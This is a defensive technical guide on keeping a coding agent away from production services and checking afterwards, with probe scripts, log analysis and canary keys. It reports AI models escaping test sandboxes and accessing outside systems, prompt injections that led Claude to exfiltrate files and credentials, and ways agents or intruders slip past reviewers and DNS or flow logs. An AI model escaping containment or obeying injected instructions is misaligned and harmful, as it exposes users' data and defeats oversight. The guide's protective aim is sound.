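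A limit on refusals can stop a stuck agent sooner. Joshi suggests ending the agent's turn after several refusals but gives no firm number. The shop could start with a limit of five refusals for the same host, then have a developer decide whether the task needs a test double, a package or a different approach.

The increase in cost varied about tenfold between the pairs of model and harness in Boundary-Bench, so an average may be far off for any one pair. Before starting the full batch, the developers should try ten of the tasks under the rule, with the model and harness they plan to use, and use the averages from that trial instead of the benchmark's.

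## What the environment cannot prevent

Even if the shop's block works as the developers configured it, the agent's work can lead to a live call. Somebody may approve an exception, and the code the agent writes will eventually run outside the block.

### Approvals that lift the block

When a sandboxed command fails in Claude Code, the harness prompts the model to work out why. If the sandbox seems to be the cause, the model can ask to rerun the command with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter. The request goes through the normal permission rules, and if the developer approves it, the command runs with the developer's own network access. Anthropic provides this option for tools that can't work inside the sandbox.

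Suppose one of the shop's developers relies on this sandbox instead of a container, on a laptop where `DATABASE_URL` still holds the production address. The agent runs `npm test`, and the sandbox blocks the connection. The agent then reports a network error and asks to rerun the tests outside the sandbox. The request sounds reasonable, so the developer approves it, and the tests empty the production orders table.

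Some approvals last longer than one command. According to OpenAI, a Codex user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Users can also write permanent rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which permits almost anything. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex session with no sandbox and no prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface".

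The shop's container limits the damage because an approval inside the harness can't change what the proxy allows. But a developer can still approve a new destination through Docker's prompt.

### How carefully people approve

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it later reported 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Codex's automatic reviewer also approves about 99% of requests. The share of dangerous requests that people catch is more informative, and it was low in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

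In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers who use coding agents how often they approved each of seven kinds of agent action without close review. They recruited respondents through social media and Prolific, a paid-survey platform, over five weeks in August and September 2026. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, incomplete answers and responses completed implausibly fast.

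Of the developers surveyed, 64% said they "often" or "very often" approved at least one kind of action without examining it closely. The share was highest, at 36%, for using the internet, outside APIs or connected tools, which are the actions most likely to produce a live call. It was lowest, at 21%, for reading secrets and other sensitive files.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a gap small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). Heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long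 people had used agents.

However, developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines an agent changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to production settings without scrutiny. The answers are self-reported, the sample is not representative, and none of these associations shows a cause. Still, a developer who reads every line of code may not read the approval prompts with equal care.

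*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the command. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

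### Automatic reviewers

Codex's Auto-review sends requests to leave the sandbox to a separate Codex agent instead of the user. The reviewer considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It gives the main agent a reason for each rejection, and repeated rejections end the run. According to OpenAI, the action doesn't run if the review fails or times out.

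Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of its use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

In another test, which used invented dangerous requests, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of the overeager ones and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. The second figure excludes deletions and data tampering, and including them lowers it to 90.2%. OpenAI considers most of the extra misses too minor to block, but deletion caused the damage in most of the incidents described earlier.

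The reviewer has limits that a higher score wouldn't remove. It approves some risky actions if the user explicitly asked for them, so it may let a user's mistake through. It never reviews actions inside the sandbox. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on it to guarantee security or to protect against a model that hides its intentions.

Small risks also add up over a session. Suppose an agent makes 40 requests to run something outside the sandbox, and one request in 200 would make a harmful live call. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the reviewing model caught 89%. If each request is independent of the others, the chance of at least one harmful call is

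1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))<sup>*n*</sup>

where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful requests the reviewer catches, and *n* is the number of requests.

| Who reviews the requests | One session (40 requests) | Twenty sessions (800 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because of a standing approval | 18% | 98% |
| A person who catches 13.6% | 16% | 97% |
| A model that catches 89% | 2% | 36% |

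The one-in-200 figure is invented, so the comparison between rows matters more than the percentages. With these catch rates, a person at the prompt is barely better than a standing approval. The model does much better but still leaves a substantial risk over a month.

Real requests aren't independent. A wrong address in a settings file makes every test run harmful, so dangerous requests tend to cluster in a few sessions. Fewer sessions would then go wrong than the table shows, but a reviewer who misjudged the command once would probably misjudge it again. Reviewers also tire, so they catch a smaller share of dangerous requests as a long session goes on.

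OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers who see too many routine requests to fix the sandbox's boundary first, for example by adding a scratch folder to the places commands may write. Dangerous requests will still appear, but they are easier to notice among fewer harmless ones. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Switching off the option to leave the sandbox eliminates the risk from approving such requests.

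### Code that runs after the session

The purpose of the agent's work is to produce code that will run in production, where the agent's network rule doesn't apply. Suppose the shop's developers ask for a feature that resends receipts when the first attempt fails. The agent adds a column called `receipt_sent_at` to the orders table, and writes this code to run whenever the shop's server starts:

```js
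const since = process.env.RECEIPTS_SINCE ?? "2000-01-01";
const orders = await db.ordersWithoutReceipt(since);
for (const order of orders) {
  await mail.sendReceipt(order);
}
```

The first line reads a starting date from the settings and uses 1 January 2000 if there isn't one. That default causes a live call in four steps:

1. In the container, the agent sets `RECEIPTS_SINCE` to yesterday. The test database holds six invented orders, two of them recent. The email double records two receipts, as the test expects, and no command tries to leave the container.
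2. A developer reviews the change, takes the old date for a harmless placeholder and pushes the code to the main branch.
3. The release job adds the new column to the production database. The column is empty for all 18,000 past orders, because the shop has never recorded this before.
4. The live server starts the new code. Nobody has set `RECEIPTS_SINCE` there, so the server finds 18,000 orders with no recorded receipt and emails every one of those customers.

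The agent's session was clean. The server used its own key to contact a service it is supposed to contact, so a stricter network rule for the agent would not have stopped the call.

The code should instead stop with an error if the setting is missing. It could also refuse to send more than 50 receipts in one run without a developer's confirmation. During review, developers can search each change for new settings and ask what happens if the live server lacks them. They can also run the job once in a mode that only counts the receipts, where they would probably notice a count of 18,000.

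The agent's code can also run outside the block before release, when a push to a branch starts automated tests or when a colleague runs it in an ordinary terminal. The colleague may type only `make`, but that command runs whatever the project's Makefile contains, and the agent can edit the Makefile (Holloran, *Sandboxing Coding Agents*, 2026).

Anthropic warns against letting sandboxed commands write to shell startup files outside the project, such as `.bashrc`, or to folders that hold programs, because another user or process may later run those files outside the sandbox.

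The shop can reduce these risks by applying the agent-phase rule to unreviewed code wherever it runs. Tests on the agent's branches then run without production credentials or outside network access, and colleagues run those branches in the container.

### Editable settings, broad permissions and sandbox flaws

If the agent can edit the files that define its own limits, it can loosen them for the next session. Codex guards against this by keeping the `.codex`, `.agents` and `.git` folders read-only inside a project the agent can otherwise change. Protecting `.git` matters because it can hold scripts that git runs automatically when a developer commits. The shop's developers should keep the proxy's policy and the container's definition outside the project folder they share with the agent.

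Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project run code before Claude Code had asked whether to trust the folder. In the simplest case, an attacker put a hook in a repository's settings file, and Claude Code ran it on startup. Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user has agreed. Instruction files are also a risk. A prompt injection that gets into CLAUDE.md persists across sessions, because the agent reads the file at the start of each one.

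A permitted connection can also allow more than the team intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs commands in a virtual machine that is allowed to contact `api.anthropic.com` because the product needs that service. Someone outside Anthropic showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's key to the service. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the host was approved. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, and now recommends treating each allowed host as permission to use everything it offers.

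Tools can also act outside the environment's control. Anthropic runs Cowork's local MCP servers outside the virtual machine, partly because some need programs on the user's computer, such as databases. A remote tool can also change after a developer approves it, so the approval may come to cover different behaviour.

Finally, the sandbox itself may have a flaw. OpenAI models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's production systems. This prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems because a misconfigured test environment had left the internet reachable. Both companies were testing hacking skills, which makes escapes much more likely than in work on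 a web shop.

Cowork's virtual machine and the established isolation software in Anthropic's products have been dependable, but Anthropic built its own proxy, and that proxy let the upload through. A small team should therefore use a widely tested sandbox, keep it updated and write as little of its own enforcement code as possible.

### How recent models behave at the boundary

A flaw in the sandbox does more harm if the model tends to exploit it. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported fewer sandbox escapes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

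The improvement matters to ordinary developers because Mythos 5.2 and the widely available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable adds safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

Agents reach outside their sandbox more often than they misuse what they find there. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and puts something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once there they misbehaved far less often than earlier models. Simple measures reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. These measures included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses, both of which are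 easy to copy.

The researchers deliberately built gaps into their sandboxes. In the shop, the agent would first need to find a gap, so none of these rates predicts what will happen there.

Supervision is becoming harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from AISI, found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Developers may therefore be getting models that misbehave less often but are harder to catch when they do.

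### Is enforcement enough?

Some engineers treat enforcement as the only real boundary. Willison accepts that the automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex seem to work well, but unlike a sandbox, they still depend on a model judging each action correctly. Holloran would keep approval prompts only as a "speed bump".

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee asking for help with a task and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt contained instructions to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences are designed to catch actions the user didn't ask for, and here the request came from the user. A file restriction or a network block would have stopped the credentials from being sent.

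Enforcement is the best defense against wrong addresses, prompt injection and overeager commands during the session. It also stops unsafe approvals if the developers remove the option to make exceptions. Without exceptions, each new tool or host needs its own configuration, which is why Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance". Enforcement doesn't affect code that runs after release, and it can't protect against a flaw that nobody has found.

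AISI and Anthropic argue for combining enforcement with better training and supervision of models. After its July incident, AISI called secure environments essential but also investigated why the model had attacked. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), blames that incident and its own three on a failure of operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) adds that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what the models can do.

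Model-level protection helps where enforcement has a gap. A well-trained model may report a sandbox flaw instead of using it, and a reviewing model may reject a dangerous request that a tired developer would approve. A good model might also flag the default date in the receipt code. But Anthropic's reviewing model catches only about 83% of overeager actions, and the company concludes that model-level protection isn't enough on its own. The shop's developers also can't train the model, so they can only choose one, tell it the rules and supervise it.

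A third position is that the service should make the harmful call impossible, as Madden argues for databases. Of the three approaches, only this one still works when the call comes from the shop's own live server. If the email provider capped the shop at 500 messages an hour, the receipt job would reach at most 500 customers in the first hour, and a developer would have time to stop it. Limits set by the service also protect against sandbox flaws and mistaken approvals, because they apply wherever the request starts.

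But a service often can't distinguish a bad request from a good one. Anthropic had to put the fix for the Cowork uploads in the virtual machine, because on its servers a Cowork request looks the same as any other customer's. The email provider can't recognise an unwanted receipt, and a cap low enough to prevent all harm would also block the shop's real receipts.

The shop should put enforcement first because it covers the whole session and needs little attention once running. The developers should use the time this saves to review what happens after release, since neither the container nor the model's good behaviour would have stopped the 18,000 emails.

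## Checking that the agent reached no outside service

The container and the proxy should keep the shop's agent away from real services, but somebody still has to check that they did. "The agent didn't touch production" is too vague to check. A claim that a reviewer can test names the services, the period and the processes. Suppose the agent spent the afternoon of Tuesday 1 December 2026 fixing the rounding of partial refunds. The developers write:

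> Between 14:05 and 15:20, no process in the agent's container connected to the payment service, the email service or the production database.

This doesn't cover setup, when npm downloads packages from a public registry. It also doesn't cover requests to the model's provider and the documentation sites, which the proxy allows, or any job that GitHub starts after a push. Each of these needs a separate check.

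### Could not, did not, and no sign that it did

To say that the agent could not reach an outside service, you need a working block that covered every process the claim covers for the whole period. To say that it did not reach one, you need records complete enough that a call would have appeared in them. If you checked a few places and found nothing, you can say only that you found no sign of a call.

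| Conclusion | Strongest evidence | Weaker evidence, strongest first |
|---|---|---|
| Could not | Probes that failed to get out before and after the session, with the same rules in force throughout | Probes from an earlier session; the settings file; the vendor's description of the product |
| Did not | Kernel, proxy and service records that agree and have no gaps | The service's records alone; the proxy's log alone |
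| No sign that it did | Partial logs with no call in them | A planted key that nobody used; passing tests; a clean diff; the agent's own report |

Whether a reviewer can write that the agent did not reach an outside service depends on how complete the logs are. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a survey in which nobody in a city reports a burglary. That is fairly good evidence that there were none if 99% of residents answered, but poor evidence if only 10% did. Gaps are common in agent logs too. At the strictest level of Boundary-Bench, Davidovich and colleagues counted refused actions in only 2,051 of 3,204 runs, because they used only records they could verify as complete. Assuming the other runs had no refused actions would have made the agents look better behaved than the evidence supported.

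The agent's own report comes last because the agent often doesn't know what its commands contacted. If it ran `npm test` and saw the tests pass, it can honestly report that it called nothing, even if a test opened a connection to production. An admission is better evidence than a denial, and on the Supabase site the agent's own message was the first warning that the data was gone.

### Probes before and after the session

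A pre-flight probe attempts a forbidden connection before the agent starts. For Boundary-Bench, Davidovich and colleagues ran a set of probes in every sandbox. Direct probes tried operations that the policy forbids. Bypass probes tried to get around the policy using nested shells, numerical addresses, unusual ports and child processes. Other probes checked that permitted operations still worked, since a container with a broken network would pass every test of the block. When a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the sandbox and started a new one.

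The shop can do the same with a short script:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
fail() { echo "Probe failed: $1"; exit 1; }
proxy() { curl -s -o /dev/null -m 10 -w '%{http_connect}' "https://$1"; }
direct() { timeout 5 bash -c "</dev/tcp/$1/$2" 2>/dev/null; }

[ "$(proxy example.com)" = 403 ] || fail "no refusal for example.com"
[ "$(proxy api.payments.example)" = 403 ] || fail "no refusal for payments"
direct 1.1.1.1 443 && fail "a connection skipped the proxy"
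direct 1.1.1.1 53 && fail "a connection skipped the proxy on port 53"
[ "$(proxy api.anthropic.com)" = 200 ] || fail "no route to the model"
direct testdb 5432 || fail "no route to the test database"
```

The `proxy` function requests a host through the proxy and prints the proxy's response. The `direct` function opens a plain connection without using the proxy. It connects to 1.1.1.1, a public DNS service that is harmless to contact. It uses a numerical address because a failed name lookup would look just like a block.

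A failed connection is evidence of a block only if the connection would otherwise have worked. The developers should try 1.1.1.1 once from the laptop itself, where the connection should succeed. Trying to reach the production database at 10.0.4.12 from the container would show very little, because the laptop is off the company network and the attempt would fail even without a block.

The developers keep the script in a read-only folder outside the project and start the agent with `/checks/probes.sh && claude`, so the agent doesn't start if a probe fails. They run the script again after the session in case an approval gave the agent access to a new host.

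Probes miss any route that nobody thought to try and any rule that somebody opened and closed between the two runs. They also test only the environment they run in, so a team that relies on Claude Code's or Codex's own sandbox has to run the script as a command inside the harness. An ordinary terminal is outside that sandbox.

### Proxy, DNS and flow logs

The proxy's log records the time, host and decision for each connection through it. The log belongs outside the container, because an agent with root access could edit a log kept inside. It doesn't include connections that bypass the proxy and, without TLS inspection, it doesn't show what a program sent to the host.

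An allowed request doesn't always reach the outside service, either. A proxy may answer it from a cache, as the one in the *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* can, so a reviewer has to know which requests the proxy forwarded.

The harness keeps its own logs. In Codex, these include the user's prompts and the results of tool calls. OpenAI uses them alongside ordinary security alerts, which show that a process made a connection but not what the user had asked for. The logs can also contain secrets, and OpenAI advises developers to keep keys out of them.

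When the firewall for Copilot's cloud agent blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A pull request with no warning is only weak evidence that the agent reached no outside service, because GitHub doesn't warn about requests that the firewall allows or that don't go through it.

A DNS log lists the domain names a machine looked up. In Amazon's cloud, each entry includes the name, the time and the machine that made the query, according to AWS's *Resolver query logging*. But the log omits repeat lookups that the resolver answers from its cache, so ten calls to one host may leave a single entry. A program that connects directly to an IP address, such as 10.0.4.12, makes no lookup and leaves no entry. Last Week in AWS points out that programs can also avoid the log by querying another resolver, unless the team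 blocks outgoing traffic on port 53.

Cloud flow logs record traffic by address and port, whatever the protocol. They are useful when the agent runs on a rented server, but they also have gaps. AWS's *Flow log limitations* lists several kinds of traffic that are never logged, including lookups through Amazon's DNS server and requests to 169.254.169.254, where a server fetches information about itself. On many servers that information includes temporary credentials, so an agent could obtain them without leaving a log entry. AWS may also skip records when it runs short of capacity. The `log-status` field marks where records were skipped, and a reviewer should search for these marks before counting anything.

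### Tracing a connection to a process

Network logs usually show which machine made a connection, but not which program. On Linux, a feature called eBPF runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, where they can record each connection and the process that opened it. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to observe an agent's encrypted traffic and system calls from outside the agent.

*Securing GitHub Copilot in GitHub Actions with Harden-Runner* (Kurmi, 2025) shows why it matters which process made each connection. In its example, Copilot had to write a small program that draws text in an image and reads it back. The trace begins with two processes that were starting MCP servers, one of which downloaded ten packages from npm's registry. A reviewer who saw only a list of hosts might have attributed those downloads to the agent's commands. Kurmi's company sells the tracing tool, but anyone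 can inspect the run.

Delayed calls are harder to trace. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds an hourly job to cron, the Linux scheduler. An hour later, after the agent has exited, cron runs a script that connects to an attacker. The harness's log includes the command that installed the job but not the connection. A tracer that follows only the agent's child processes also misses the connection, because cron started the script.

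AgentLoupe labels each exchange between the agent and its model. The label passes to the processes that follow from the exchange, and to the files and sockets they use. When cron opens the script, the script's label passes to the new process, so a reviewer can trace the connection back to the original request. The tool increased the running time of three tasks by between 4.5% and 8.0%. Bao and colleagues tried it on only two attacks and have not measured how often it mislabels something or misses a link.

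The shop deletes its container after each session, which also removes any scheduled job inside it. But a script in the project folder would survive, and running it later outside the container would require a separate trace.

A kernel trace only records activity on the kernel where it runs. On Linux, containers share the laptop's kernel, but on a Mac they run in a virtual machine, so the tracer has to run inside that virtual machine. A trace on the laptop can't record the connections a remote MCP server makes. A tracer that watches only the usual system calls may also miss connections that a program opens through `io_uring`.

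### What the service recorded

The best place to check is the records of the service that would have received the call, because they don't depend on how anyone set up the laptop. In Amazon's cloud, AWS, the CloudTrail log records most requests, including the caller's address and the function it used. Tracebit, a security company, quotes AWS's estimate that entries arrive about five minutes after a call on average, though AWS doesn't guarantee this. A reviewer who checks right after the session may therefore look before the entries have appeared.

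CloudTrail doesn't record everything, as Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* also warns. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a fallback, an AWS report that shows when each key was last used and on which Amazon service. The report can be four hours out of date, and it doesn't include the caller's address or the function called.

A last-use time helps most with a key that should be idle. The shop's live server uses its payment key all day, so you can't tell from that key's last-use time whether the agent used it too. The test key should have been idle since the weekly contract test, so any later use needs an explanation.

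Some services don't record anything useful by default. PostgreSQL, for example, doesn't log successful connections unless `log_connections` is on, so the developers have to turn it on before the session. They can also miss a call if they don't think to check that service's records, which is another reason to keep the inventory of routes up to date.

### Planted keys

A canary credential is a key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use is a warning. Thinkst gives out AWS keys of this kind. They have no permissions and belong to an account Thinkst runs, so using one can't damage anything. A developer saves the key where a real one would be, and Thinkst sends an alert when the key is used. According to Canarytokens' *AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, Amazon's logging can delay the alert by 2 to 30 minutes.

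Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* describes how an attacker stole secrets from the company's code repositories and ran TruffleHog, a tool that tests whether stolen keys work. Testing a planted AWS key set off an alarm. A free version of the key would not have done so, because TruffleHog recognises those without contacting Amazon.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of an alert. If an attacker can see *m* real keys and *k* canaries and picks one at random, the chance is

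*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

where *β* is the chance that the alarm misses the use of a canary. With one real key, three canaries and an alarm that misses 5% of uses, the result is about 71%. Agents rarely pick at random, though. An agent that wants to issue a refund will look for a payment key and ignore three AWS keys, and the chance of an alert then falls towards zero.

If each task has its own canary, a team can trace a leak to the session that caused it. The benchmark in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) gives each canary a random six-character ending, one of about 2.2 billion possibilities. It searches the agent's output for the string, which also catches a key that the agent copied but never used. The benchmark's strings start with "CANARY", which a model could easily notice, so a team should choose a less obvious prefix.

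In the shop's container, the absence of a canary alert adds little evidence, because if the agent tried the key there, the proxy would refuse the connection to Amazon and no alert would be sent. An alert would be serious, because it would mean that the block had let a connection through or that the key had left the container.

### Reviewing the refund session

The numbers in this example are invented. The developer who didn't run the session reviews it, checking the records before reading the agent's summary.

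The reviewer first checks which configuration was in force, since it may not match the project's settings file. In Codex, for instance, `network_access = true` in a user's own configuration gives commands network access, according to OpenAI. On larger teams, an administrator can set requirements that users can't override. In the shop, the reviewer confirms that the proxy's rules were the same before and after the session, that the probes passed at 14:03 and 15:22, and that nobody approved an exception.

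Next, the reviewer compares the kernel trace with the proxy's log. The trace has 65 outgoing connection attempts from the container, not counting those to the test database, and the log has 62.

| Connections from the container | Kernel trace | Proxy log |
|---|---|---|
| To the proxy | 62 | 62: 55 to the model's service, 5 to documentation sites, 2 refused |
| Directly to 10.0.4.12, port 5432 | 3 | None |
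| Total | 65 | 62 |

The kernel trace shows 62 connections to the proxy and three that went straight towards the production database. PostgreSQL drivers don't use the proxy, so it had nothing to record for those three. If the proxy had lost three entries, the trace would show 65 connections to it.

The trace also shows which process made each attempt and how the attempt ended. The attempts, at 14:22, 14:41 and 15:03, each came from a `node` process that `npm test` had started. Each failed with the error "Network is unreachable", so nothing left the container. The agent had run the full test suite three times. One old test, which checks the monthly sales report, has the production address written into it. The guard for database tests checks only the port, so it let this test through.

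If the proxy's log had been longer than the trace, the reviewer would have looked for a process outside the trace that was using the same proxy, or for events the tracer had dropped.

The reviewer then queries the services. During the session, the payment company received 41 requests with the live key, all from the live server's address. The test key was last used in Sunday's contract test. The email provider sent 17 messages, and each matches an order in the live shop. The production database accepted connections only from the live server.

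After that, the reviewer reads the change for live addresses and keys. This command lists the files in which the agent added or removed one:

```sh
git diff --name-only -G'[rs]k_live_|10\.0\.4\.12|payments\.example' main...HEAD
```

It finds nothing because the agent never edited the old test. Searching the whole project with `git grep -l '10\.0\.4\.12'` finds that test. The reviewer also looks for new files containing realistic service responses, since the agent may have saved one from a live call.

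Finally, the reviewer copies the branch into a new folder, installs the packages again and runs the tests in a fresh container that can reach only the test database. A failure would suggest that some test had depended on an outside service, or that setup had missed a package. All 214 tests pass, but the new trace includes another attempt to connect to 10.0.4.12.

The old test passes because it catches the connection error and carries on. It would also pass on an open network, where it would read real customers' orders. Passing tests are therefore poor evidence that nothing called production. A clean diff is also poor evidence because it shows only what the agent left in the files, and an agent could issue a refund with one `curl` command without changing any file.

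The verdict is short enough to attach to the pull request:

```
Session: 1 December 2026, 14:05 to 15:20, partial-refund rounding
Payment service: no connection
Email service: no connection
Production database: no connection; 3 attempts failed in the container
Evidence: probes at 14:03 and 15:22, kernel trace, proxy log,
  records from all three services, offline rerun
Not checked: setup, jobs that the push starts, text sent to the model
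Follow-up: remove 10.0.4.12 from the sales report test;
  make the database guard check the host as well as the port
```

The reviewer writes "no connection" rather than "no connection was possible" because the probes tried only a few routes. Without the kernel trace, the service records would still have supported the same verdict for these three services, but nobody would have found the faulty test.

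Doing all of this by hand for every session would take two developers too long. A script can run the probes, compare the counts and search the change each time. A person can do the full review when the counts differ, when the rules change, or for an occasional random session.

### What repeated clean runs support

One clean session says little about the next. Many clean sessions say more, and there is a simple way to work out how much. If each run has a chance *p* of making a live call, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs are all clean is

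(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. If one run in 100 made a live call, 300 clean runs in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

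A rate just under the 1% bound would still mean nearly ten live calls in the next 1,000 runs, and one of them could delete the orders table. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs. A single live call in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the past runs are comparable to future ones and independent of each other. Three hundred sessions with last month's model are weak evidence about a new model, and 300 bug fixes are weak evidence about a database migration. Repeating the same task 300 times with the same settings file can't reveal a mistake that the file doesn't contain. The past rate also doesn't limit how often the agent will reach an outside service if a stranger plants a prompt injection in a bug report.

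The hardest condition to meet is that the check would have caught any live call. If it catches only a share *d* of live calls, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). With a check that catches half, 300 clean runs support a bound of 2%. If *d* is unknown, there is no bound. Medical researchers have the same difficulty. In *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007) advise readers to ask how rigorously a study looked for side effects, because active monitoring finds far more of them than waiting for reports. Likewise, a team that improves its tracing may find more calls even if the agent hasn't changed.

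Runs with missing logs don't count as clean. If 60 of the 300 runs have incomplete records, the bound for the other 240 is 1.25%, and that is too low if logs tend to go missing in the runs where something went wrong.

The team also has to decide whether to count connections to production or attempts to connect. The refund session included at least one attempt but no connection, so it was clean only if the team counts connections. Counting attempts gives an earlier warning, since it shows how often the shop depends on the block.

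### Signed and tamper-evident logs

These checks are reliable only if nobody has altered the logs. A tamper-evident log makes alterations visible. One common design gives each entry a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the entry's text and the previous entry's hash. If somebody changes or deletes an entry in the middle, the hashes after it no longer match. Somebody with full access could recompute them all, so the logging system also signs the latest hash with a private key, or sends it to another machine at regular intervals.

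Coding harnesses are starting to include such logs. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that seals its audit logs with two keys. They also want to keep an agent under an attacker's influence from using the audit trail to learn how the system is laid out. The shop has the same reason to keep the agent from reading its proxy log, which lists hosts and the rules that apply to them.

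A signature shows that a record hasn't changed since the system signed it, but not that the record was true or complete. Even a signed proxy log will omit direct connections that never reached the proxy. An intruder who controls the logging program can also feed it false entries before it signs them.

For two developers who trust each other, sending the logs to a separate account that can add files but not change them is probably enough. Signatures are more useful when an outsider has to rely on the record, such as a customer's auditor or a payment company investigating a disputed refund.

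### When the check finds a call

Suppose the proxy's log for the refund session had contained an allowed connection to `dashboard.payments.example` at 14:48, because somebody had restored the old wildcard rule. Nobody can recall a request once the service has received it. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell for agents that therefore decides on each network request before sending it, although it holds back file changes until a command has finished. The shop's proxy would already have let the request through, so the developers would have to find out what it did.

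1. They stop the agent and preserve the evidence. They copy the proxy log, the kernel trace, the session's transcript and the container's files to the separate account before anything expires. They don't ask the agent to clean up, because that could destroy the record. If a key is in use at that moment, they revoke it first and copy the logs afterwards.
2. They revoke every credential that the process could have used. The container shouldn't hold a live key, but a call to the dashboard may have used somebody's login, so they also end all open dashboard sessions. If the call used a canary, they follow Grafana Labs' advice to keep the old one for the investigation and plant a new one.
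3. They ask the payment company what it received and what changed. They give it the time and the laptop's public address, and ask for every request, refund and changed setting from that address. If something needs reversing, they ask about the deadline straight away, because a service may keep deleted data or hold a payment for only a short time.
4. They correct the rule. Here they replace the wildcard with the exact names of the documentation sites, and add the dashboard to the probes so that the agent can't start if the mistake comes back.

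The kernel trace shows which program made the connection, and a record of the files it read would help the developers work out what data may have left. Kim and colleagues' shell monitors file reads because a command can send a file without the file's contents appearing in the agent's conversation. Without that record, the developers must assume the program could have sent anything in the container. If that includes customer data, they may have a legal duty to tell the customers or a regulator.

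They also search the logs of earlier sessions, back to the day somebody restored the wildcard, because a route can stay open for a long time before anyone checks it. Hegelich and colleagues cite a case from late 2026 in which a defence contractor connected a personal coding agent to a Pentagon network. The agent ran there for two months and sent login credentials and a map of the network to an outside website.

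In the shop's case, the payment company's records show only one request, for the dashboard's login page. The developers record it as a harmless live call and restart their count of clean runs under the corrected rule.
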